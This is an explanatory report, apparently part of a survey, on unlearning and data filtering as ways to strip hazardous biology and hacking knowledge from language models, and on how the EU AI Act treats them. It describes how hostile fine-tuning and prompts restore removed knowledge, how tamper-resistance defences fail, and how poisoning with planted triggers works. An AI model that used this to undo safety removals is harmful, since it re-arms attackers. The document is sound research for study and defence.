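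extraction strength = 1 − (smallest k that works) / |y|

If a model needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it can finish the rest, its extraction strength is 0.75, and if it needs 18, its extraction strength is 0.10. A multiple-choice test doesn't measure this ability because it doesn't require the model to produce the text itself.

The table gives average extraction strength for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, before and after brief further training on the retained text, the forgotten text or both. The last row shows results for a pruning method that Chen and colleagues developed. The utility scores are from before the further training.

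| Model | Before | Retained text | Forgotten text | Both | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Pruning | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.195 | 0.555 |

Before any further training, the RMU model looks slightly better than the reference. After the same amount of training on both kinds of text, the RMU model can complete most of the forgotten answers, while the reference has hardly changed. Most of what returned in the RMU model must therefore have been there already. Knowledge from main training may behave differently, but the WMDP results support the same conclusion.

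### Why large changes can be easy to reverse

Chen and colleagues argue that how far a model's weights have moved is, on its own, a poor guide to how hard the model is to restore. *From Dormant to Deleted* had proposed roughly that greater distance makes restoration harder, based on image classifiers. In the 3-billion-weight model, RMU and NPO moved the weights almost equally far (1.49 and 1.51), but extraction strength after the strongest test was 0.755 for RMU and 0.281 for NPO. Chen and colleagues also added random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until its weights had moved about as far as their own pruning method moves them. Before any further training, the noisy model's cybersecurity accuracy was 0.562, against 0.583 for the original, so the noise had removed very little, even though a measure of distance would have rated this model almost as robust as the pruned one.

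They think the location of the change matters more. During fine-tuning, the update to a weight is proportional to the activation of its input on the fine-tuning text. If that input has an activation of 2 on hazardous text and 0 on ordinary text, training on ordinary text never changes the weight, so an edit to it survives. If the activation is 2 on both, ordinary fine-tuning can push the weight back towards its old value.

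To turn this into a score, they rate each weight by how much more it matters for forgotten text than for retained text. With W for the weight's value, and x_f and x_r for the activity of its input on each kind of text, the ratings are

F = |W| × x_f / x_r  and  R = |W| × x_r / x_f

A weight of 0.5 whose input is active at 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text has an F of 2 and an R of 0.125. The score is high when the largest edits fall on weights with a high F and avoid those with a high R:

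score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D holds the squared change in every weight, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers line up. Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much knowledge came back, compared with −0.36 for distance. The score separates edits to a few chosen weights from edits spread over all of them, but it is little help in ranking the spread-out methods. The explanation is also weaker when the fine-tuning includes the forgotten text, because that text reactivates the relevant inputs.

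Xiao and colleagues give a related explanation in terms of directions. They found that a few directions account for most of the variation in a model's internal activity, and that unlearning mostly changes the activity along these. Relearning reverses changes along those directions first. In a simplified linear model, the share of the change that T steps of relearning undo along one direction is about

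1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is how much the activity varies along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one, five steps undo 99 percent of the change along the dominant direction and 5 percent along the minor one.

Both accounts would explain why RMU is so easy to reverse. RMU moves the model's internal representations of all hazardous text toward one point, so the change is nearly the same for every topic. Training that undoes it for a few documents will therefore probably undo it for many others.

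### Defences and their limits

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model to resist hostile fine-tuning. The developer simulates such an attack, measures how much hazardous ability returns, and adjusts the starting weights so that less would return next time. The developer also keeps training the model on ordinary tasks. Because each update requires a simulated attack, the method needs much more computation than ordinary unlearning.

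The survey on cyber defence describes an alternative that needs less computation. It combines NPO with training that seeks a flat region, where small changes to the weights make little difference. Plain NPO leaves the model in a sharp dip, where a small change can undo the unlearning. The combined method reportedly matched TAR, the best-known form of tamper-resistant training. But Xiao and colleagues tried the same flatness technique on several unlearning methods and found small, inconsistent gains, often with a loss of general ability.

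Papers on newer defences report larger effects. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests one called BECON on Zephyr-7B. After relearning with 60 samples, the model with ordinary NPO answered 63 percent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, about as many as the original Zephyr. The version with BECON answered 36 percent correctly, which is still clearly above chance.

Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant directions from the calculation of the unlearning loss, which forces the change into minor ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, their best version had a biology accuracy of 22.8 percent, which rose only to 26.4 after relearning. Its MMLU score was 64.5, against 65.1 for the original model. With the same unlearning method and no defence, biology accuracy rose from 29.9 to 58.8 percent. Most of the improvement came from an earlier technique called CIR, which filters common directions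 out of each update. CIR alone held accuracy after relearning to 29.7 percent, while the new technique alone left it at 57.5. When two directions were removed instead of eight, biology accuracy after relearning was 36.7 percent.

Chen and colleagues' pruning method sets to zero a small share of the weights that matter mainly for the forgotten text. It lowered their 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score on WMDP cybersecurity from 0.583 to 0.429, and the score was 0.417 after further training on retained text. After the same training, an RMU version's score rose from 0.479 to 0.552. But pruning also lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.788 to 0.668, a loss few developers would accept in a general-purpose model.

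Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make slowness itself the goal. They define the delay as the extra error, added up over every step of relearning:

delay = sum over steps of (error after that step − error of a fully trained model)

Suppose a fully trained model has an error of 0.1 on the forgotten data. An unlearned model whose error goes 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 has a delay of 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. If the error falls from 0.7 by 0.1 per step, the delay is 2.1. Both models start with the same error, so an accuracy test straight after unlearning would not distinguish them.

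Tran and Woo prove that the delay can't exceed the model's excess loss on the forgotten data multiplied by the loss's condition number, which measures how hard the loss is to minimise by gradient descent. Their method tries to increase both by using gradient ascent and pulling the weights towards random values. But raising this upper bound doesn't guarantee a longer delay, because their lower bound is zero. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex, with a single valley, and that training always reaches the bottom, neither of which is true of a large language model.

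The main objection to all these defences is that the people who propose them usually also choose the attacks used to test them. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing open-weight models, notes that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside tests have found resistance to several hundred at best. In the toolkit's own tests, defences added after the main training largely failed. Figures such as 26.4 percent after relearning are therefore best read as results for a particular, small amount of hostile training. An attacker can train for longer or try a different kind of training, and Xiao and colleagues list misleading prompts and compression of the weights among the routes they didn't test.

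Companies download open-weight models to fine-tune them, so a defence that makes a model resist all further training leaves it of little use to them. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) addresses this by adding a training stage after RMU. On Llama-3.2-3B, the extra stage reduced the return of hazardous knowledge after both hostile and harmless fine-tuning, and the model learned a new task, sorting news stories, better than with RMU alone. Retained knowledge and general ability fell slightly.

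An attacker who already has the hazardous text can teach it to a model despite any defence, just as an attacker with photographs of a person's face can teach a model that face. Unlearning can reasonably aim to make this no easier than it would be with a model that had never learned the material. A company that runs its model on its own servers has an easier task. Li and colleagues suggest that it could apply unlearning again after a customer has fine-tuned the model, before anyone uses the result. They acknowledged in 2024 that their method didn't prevent relearning in open models.

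### The dual-use boundary

Much of the knowledge that WMDP tests also has legitimate uses. The largest biology category in the 2024 version, with 345 of 1,520 questions, covers research on viral vectors, which gene therapy depends on. Li and colleagues included it because they thought wide public access to this knowledge had little value and could do harm. In cybersecurity, 1,090 of the 2,225 questions are about reading machine code, program functions and network traffic, which defenders do every day.

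Exams on neighbouring subjects measure what unlearning removes beyond the knowledge tested by WMDP. The table gives Ataee and Triantafillou's results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores comes from a method that changed almost nothing, so it approximates the original model's performance.

| Test | Questions | Almost unchanged | RMU | Adaptive RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 70% | 33% | 27% |
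| College biology | 144 | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| Virology | 166 | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 44% | 26% | 26% |
| Computer security | 100 | 82% | 58% | 32% |

Unlearning left general biology knowledge mostly intact. Adaptive RMU lowered scores on the virology and computer security exams almost to the level of guessing, although these exams test ordinary course material. Plain RMU preserved virology knowledge but still removed a large part of computer security knowledge. The original CUT experiments also showed big losses in virology and computer security, with little change in college biology or computer science.

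The overall MMLU score reflects little of this loss, because these two subjects are a small part of the exam. A developer may find an average loss of 6 points tolerable, but a nurse asking how a virus spreads, or an administrator trying to secure a network, would find the model close to useless on their subject.

The choice of retain text is probably part of the reason. Li and colleagues had collected biology and computing texts for the model to keep, but unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because the subject-specific texts tended to teach the model the unwanted material again. The training therefore included no examples of harmless virology to help the model retain that knowledge.

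Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for this spillover inside the models. They measured how sensitive a model's error on a text was to small changes in each weight, before and after unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.1 percent for hazardous text, 6.0 percent for neighbouring text and 0.2 percent for Wikipedia. The adaptive version changed it slightly more for neighbouring text (6.6 percent) than for hazardous text (6.4 percent). Across the 12 methods, however, this measure was almost unrelated to how much neighbouring knowledge the models lost, so exams are still needed to find the damage.

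Chemistry is the least explored case. Li and colleagues wrote 412 chemistry questions but didn't try to unlearn the subject, because they weren't sure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. Almost a third of the questions test general knowledge, and others cover purifying and analysing substances, which is routine laboratory work. What later happened to virology seems to justify their caution, but because of it, developers have only the biology and cybersecurity results, from which they can learn little about how unlearning would affect ordinary chemistry.

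Li and colleagues proposed to handle the conflict by giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved virologists and security professionals the full one. This only works on a hosted service, and the company would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend.

A legitimate researcher could fine-tune an open-weight model to restore the missing subject, but an attacker could do the same. When Ataee and Triantafillou retrained Llama-3.1-8B after adaptive RMU, its accuracy on a smaller set of neighbouring questions rose from 0.475 to 0.775 in biology and from 0.300 to 0.750 in computer security, exactly the original levels. The same training run also restored the hazardous knowledge. A defence that blocked this retraining would also prevent a virology laboratory from restoring the model's knowledge of its field.

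## Leaving the material out of training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge, which is why a little further training often brings it back. Developers can also remove the material from the data before training begins, which researchers call data filtering. A filtered model is the retrained reference model in the formal test, and the discarded documents are the forget set. Researchers rarely have such a model for weapons-related knowledge, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and others on data without text related to biological weapons. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK AI Security Institute.

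### Filtering biology out of the data

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens in the main phase, then on 50 billion more that contained more specialist and instructional text. To build the filter, the researchers had a larger language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen", from the 24,453 documents that the WMDP project had collected as hazardous biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of documents in the main phase contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data. The rest could go on to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish hazardous text from ordinary biology. The filtering took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used about 0.8 percent as much computation as training the model.

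The stronger version of the filter discarded every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase and 9.4 percent in the last. The weaker version did the same in the main phase, but in the last phase it kept the flagged documents that the classifier rated harmless. These were almost half of the flagged documents, so it removed only 5 percent of documents in that phase. If a similar share of flagged documents was harmless in the main phase, both versions unnecessarily discarded about 4 percent of the documents there.

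O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability from filtering when they tested the models on 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. However, they left out virology because it overlaps with the hazardous questions. Adaptive RMU did some of its worst damage in virology, and a filter that discards any document with two terms like "pathogen" probably removes much of what a model would learn about the subject.

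The researchers also found a flaw in the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent accuracy. Under the usual assumption that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, that score would imply knowing 28 percent of the answers. Some of the accuracy that remains after unlearning may therefore come from test-taking skill. To reduce this problem, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model never sees the options together, and they check which answer it gives the highest probability. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, a suppression method that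 developers apply after training.

### What the filtered models withstood

Circuit breaking, like RMU, changes the model's hidden states for hazardous text. RMU pushes them all towards one random point, while circuit breaking turns each one at right angles to its original direction. If the original state is (3, 4), the new state could be (4, −3), because their dot product, 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3), is 0. O'Brien and colleagues chose this method for comparison because an earlier study had found it the most resistant to tampering. They also tested a version that disturbs the hidden states during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, then trains the model against the result.

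They then fine-tuned all the models on two passes through the WMDP collection of hazardous biology, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Afterwards, the filtered models still had little of the hazardous knowledge. The researchers estimated that these models were more than ten times as resistant as existing safeguards added after training, which several hundred steps or fewer can usually undo. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This is what one would expect if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it.

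The 305 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the original training, and each attack took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good data, since even the WMDP material, which covers only fairly harmless topics, was expensive to make. This is plausible for a novice, but less so for a state laboratory or a trained biologist, who might already have the material. The researchers also admit that nobody knows how good an attacker's data has to be.

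One attack did succeed against the filtered models. The researchers raised a model's multiple-choice scores by altering its hidden states while it answered, but this did not raise its scores on the version without answer options. They suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts containing example questions and answers.

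They also tried teaching the models false biology, using documents that a language model had rewritten to include errors. This didn't improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough vocabulary to spot cues in the answers.

These models were small by 2025 standards and had not been trained as chatbots, and the researchers stopped training the unfiltered one when it reached about 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions. A more capable model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering. They also cite a study in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's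 open-weight model. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why filtering worked in one case and not the other.

Filtering has also done badly at preventing toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents, whereas it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere.

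### Hacking skill and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking falls somewhere between the two, because it depends on both specific facts about software flaws and ordinary programming skill. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, faced this problem before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 2.8 trillion weights, in autumn 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced this to security material in the general data for the middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

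Moonshot measured the effect with a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model gets a program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. Constantin (2026) reports these scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
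|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but K3 had failed two thirds. Without the cuts, the new model would have outperformed K3 by 57 percentage points. The cuts reduced that lead by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

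One likely reason is that the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. Anything K3 had learned about security from its original data was therefore still in the weights. K3 was already fairly capable. In tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

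The other likely reason is that the coding tasks Moonshot kept also teach the skills that hacking needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program fails. The test gives the model the source code and a hint, so it measures these general skills more than remembered facts. The WMDP questions mostly measure remembered facts, which may be why filtering looks so much better in biology. Moonshot would have to train a model of this size from scratch on filtered data to find out how much each reason matters. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking among the abilities that filtering may not be able to separate from useful ones.

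The released model is far better at hacking than K3, even though Moonshot removed security material from the training data this time. If general skill keeps rising at this rate, such filtering delays hacking ability somewhat but can't keep it low. The next model could well exceed 90.5 percent after the same filtering.

Moonshot had the more modest goal of not releasing open weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own account, the cuts helped by putting K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model in hacking ability instead of above it. But the standard is relative, so the permitted level of hacking skill rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security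 review.

Other Chinese companies took similar steps after their government proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November under a licence that allows fine-tuning, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with suitable data and enough computing power can therefore try to restore the material Moonshot left out. The 90.5 percent version gives some idea of what they could gain, although Moonshot trained it with far more resources than most attackers have.

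### What a filter lets through

The rule a filter uses to sort data also determines what it misses. In the example from Bogen and colleagues, the training data for the image generator CommonCanvas was in effect filtered by licence, and the model learned to draw Mickey Mouse from holiday snapshots that passed the filter.

A content filter would have to find nearly all of those snapshots too. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 pictures of a character, and a model needs about 200 to learn a recognisable likeness, the low end of the estimate by Verma and colleagues. The filter would then have to catch more than 98 percent of the pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows how hard this is. Even after its developers filtered the data and retrained, it produced about three times as much nudity in the I2P test as version 1.4 did after the ESD edit, which takes little compute.

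Even a perfect filter can't guarantee what the model will produce. Image generators combine concepts they learned separately, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data. They ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that a filter had approved. The risk probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A model couldn't learn from school biology which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, but one that understands code well may work out a new way to attack a program.

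### Putting the information back in the prompt

The user can also supply the missing information. TOFU's reference model was retrained without any text about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the invented author from Kuwait City, so it has perfectly unlearned him under the formal definition. But if someone pastes a short biography of him into the prompt, the model can still discuss him and will answer correctly when asked where he was born, as any competent language model would.

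Language models can learn from their prompts without any change to their weights. Unlearning limits what a model learns from training, but it doesn't stop the model from using the same knowledge when it appears later in a conversation. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this problem "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough to regulate content, and that developers will also need to filter what goes into the model and what comes out.

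O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models. They took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology collection and had a language model write a question about each one that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Models treated with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract, because the method disrupts how a model processes any text on the topic, including text in the prompt. But none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt.

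O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model trained without dangerous information can find it with a search tool, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. This seems right for a single fact in one abstract. It is less convincing for a task that draws on fifty papers, where a novice may not know which papers matter or how to reconcile them. A capable model with a search tool can do that work even if its developer left the material out of training, and it gets better at it as its general skill improves.

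A filtered model can still use dual-use material supplied after training, and a company that runs its own model can make use of this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could train one filtered model, keep the dual-use material in a separate database and connect the database only for users it trusts. A trusted virologist would then get the full information without the company having to maintain a second model. Access can't be restricted this way for an open-weight model, because its users can connect it to any source they like.

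### When each method is the only choice

| | Filtering | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before training | After training |
| Computation | About 1 percent on top of the training run | Usually far less than a training run |
| Correcting a mistake | Train again | Edit again |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Hazardous knowledge stayed low | Often restores the knowledge |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Scores still low after 10,000 steps | Most defences fail within several hundred steps |
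| Facts supplied in the prompt | The model uses them | Circuit breaking mostly blocked them |

Filtering costs little only if the developer knows what to remove before training starts. If a test of the finished model shows the filter missed something, the developer has to pay for the whole training run again. Casper and colleagues count this slow feedback among the main difficulties of filtering at scale. Unlearning takes hours or less in many published experiments, so a developer can try it, test the result and adjust.

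Filtering is the only method with good evidence that it keeps a subject out of an open-weight model even after hostile fine-tuning. It is also the only adequate response when using the material at all is wrong. If a company trained a model on images of child abuse, making the model less likely to generate them doesn't undo that wrong. Bogen and colleagues note that removing the material may be necessary in such cases, even though it doesn't prevent similar outputs.

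Unlearning is the only practical choice when the need arises after training and a new run would cost too much. Holmen, for example, had no reason to complain about ChatGPT until it generated text accusing him of murder. Unlearning is also the only practical choice for a company that builds its product on somebody else's open-weight model, because the company had no control over the original training data. It can filter its own fine-tuning data, but it can change what the model has already learned only by editing the weights or training further. Moonshot was in a similar position, although the original model was its own.

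Neither method can repair a model after its weights are public. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do that for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working and an attacker has no reason to switch. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend releasing models in stages, with limited access first. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own servers for 12 days before publishing the weights, and could have withdrawn the model only during that time.

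## Unlearning under the EU AI Act and risk-management standards

Filtering and unlearning both leave some risk, so a developer needs a standard for deciding whether the remaining risk is small enough. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to setting one. It requires certain companies to reduce certain risks. They might use unlearning to do so, but the Act doesn't require it.

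### Who has to manage which risk

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products people use, and for general-purpose AI models, which companies build those products on.

Article 9 covers high-risk systems. These include safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, which The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then judge the remaining, or residual, risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

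The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The European Union's main reason, given in the recitals, was that technical standards and the national authorities that check compliance were not in place on time. The duties themselves stayed essentially the same.

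Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must test the models, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. An open licence doesn't exempt providers from these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market.

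The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can examine models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some concerned safety testing and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and the requests themselves do not mean that it found any company had broken the law.

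Many image generators fall under neither article. Making pictures for advertisements is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Tools that do this are also unlikely to exceed 10²⁵ operations in training, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time. Even at 300 trillion operations per second, roughly the peak speed of chips at the time, that is 1.6 × 10²³ operations, about a sixtieth of the threshold. A chatbot that also makes pictures, like Grok, could still come under Article 55 through its language model.

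For most image generators, the part of the Act that matters for concept erasure is the new ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. A provider covered by the ban must have adequate safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Under the recitals, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. Lawyers at William Fry think a provider relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate.

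Companies can also use the voluntary Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in July 2024 as a supplement to its general framework for managing AI risk. It applies to any generative model, including image generators. Its twelve risk headings include "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content", which covers synthetic child abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and "Data Privacy", which covers leaks of personal information. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, but expects it to document the residual risk to its customers and users. A company could therefore follow the profile while using a weak unlearning method, as long as it recorded the weakness.

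### Where unlearning fits in the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail on which measures are sufficient. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computation threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it or excluded less advanced models some other way.

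Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Removing weapons-related knowledge directly addresses the first, and removing hacking skills directly addresses the third. Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images are only listed as examples for signatories to consider when identifying further systemic risks. They may not qualify, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and small open-weight generators can already make these images.

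The chapter gives eight examples of safety measures:

1. filtering and cleaning the training data
2. monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model
3. changing the model's behaviour, for example by fine-tuning it to refuse requests or give unhelpful answers
4. giving access in stages, for example by not publishing the weights at first
5. offering tools that help others reduce the risks
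6. techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about behaviour
7. techniques that make groups of AI agents safer
8. other emerging measures

The Code's list does not name unlearning. Most of the methods in use would fit under the third item, since RMU, for example, fine-tunes a model until its answers on hazardous topics are useless. A method that truly removed knowledge would fit better under the eighth. The formal definition of unlearning does not fit easily under the sixth, because nobody can prove values of ε and δ for a large language model. The first item covers leaving material out of training, so the Code supports filtering explicitly and unlearning only indirectly. Signatories may also use measures that aren't on the list.

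Any measure must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks and prompts designed to get around safeguards as examples. The signatory must also take into account how it releases the model. Robustness is much harder to achieve for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Most safeguards added after training fail within several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, so a provider of open weights could hardly rely on them alone for a serious risk.

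In the recitals, signatories also recognise that progress includes methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Unlearning is supposed to do roughly this, but adaptive RMU would be a poor example because it lowered virology scores almost to the level of guessing.

### Six uses for unlearning

In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) identify six ways unlearning could help to meet duties under the Act. They count only methods that change a model's weights, including retraining, and exclude output filters.

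| Use | Articles | What the provider would unlearn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9, 15 | Mislabelled or outdated examples | Finding them |
| Bias | 9, 55 | Examples or features behind unfair results | Cannot supply missing data |
| Confidentiality attacks | 9, 15, 55 | Private data that an attacker could extract | Can expose other people's data |
| Data poisoning | 15, 55 | Examples that an attacker planted | Most current methods fail |
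| Harmful outputs | 9, 55 | Data or concepts behind dangerous answers | No clear forget set |
| Copyright | 53 | Protected works | Comes too late for the training itself |

Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy and security of high-risk systems, and Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models.

Improving accuracy is the least demanding use of unlearning because the provider only has to show that the system became accurate enough, not that the model matches a retrained reference. Finding some of the bad examples may therefore be enough, although Marino and colleagues cite work in which removing only part of the polluted data could backfire.

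Unlearning can help with bias only when the cause is data the model was trained on, not data that was missing. If a diagnostic system does badly on women because few women were in the training set, deletion cannot supply the missing data. The case for using unlearning against bias under Article 55 has also weakened. Marino and colleagues relied on the first draft of the Code, which treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk in its own right, but the final version includes non-discrimination only as one of the examples to consider.

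In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that, for instance, a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. Planted examples often look like clean ones, so the provider may not be able to find them. Copyright holders can forbid the use of their works for training, and Marino and colleagues assume that a company that ignored such a ban broke the rule when it trained the model. Unlearning the work afterwards could make the model less likely to reproduce it, but wouldn't undo the breach.

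### Confidentiality and harmful outputs

A confidentiality attack extracts information about a model's training data. The Act doesn't define the term, but Marino and colleagues take it to include reconstructing training examples and working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A provider that learned its model was vulnerable to such an attack could try to unlearn the exposed records, then repeat the attack to see whether it still worked.

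Unlearning can make this problem worse. Suppose a model's average error is 1.0 on records it trained on and 2.0 on similar records it never saw. If unlearning raises the error on one person's record to 6.0, that record stands out from both groups, and an attacker can infer that it was deleted. A model retrained without the record would have an error of around 2.0 on it, so the provider should aim for that figure rather than the highest possible error. Tests on TOFU showed the same weakness in NPO, since they could still detect that the "forgotten" examples had been in the training data.

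Deleting the most exposed records can also put the remaining ones at risk. How easily an attacker can identify a record depends partly on the rest of the data, so records that were fairly safe may become the easiest to identify after the deletion. Marino and colleagues add that current methods usually fail against new kinds of attack.

They consider training with differential privacy from the start a better protection. This doesn't help a company that builds on somebody else's open-weight model, or one that discovers the weakness after training and can't afford to retrain. For these companies, approximate unlearning may be the best option left.

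The legal basis is firm for high-risk systems, because Article 15 names confidentiality attacks, but weaker for general-purpose models. Article 55 requires only "an adequate level of cybersecurity", and Marino and colleagues presume that this covers extracting training data. The security measures in the final Code aim to stop people from stealing the weights or accessing them without authorisation. The Code lists privacy separately, as an example of further risks, so a provider could follow the security rules closely and do little about memorised personal data.

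Preventing harmful outputs is the use closest to what most people hope unlearning can do. Under Article 9, the harm might be bad medical advice or stereotyped answers from a high-risk system. Under Article 55, it might be help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Marino and colleagues suggest measuring success by testing for the specific behaviour with existing benchmarks such as WMDP. They note that unlearning may need less computation than reinforcement learning, which companies often use to make models behave well.

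Three connected gaps make it difficult, perhaps impossible, to state a formal guarantee of unlearning. A broad concept has no proper forget set, a model may assemble a dangerous answer from harmless documents, and wider deletion also removes useful knowledge.

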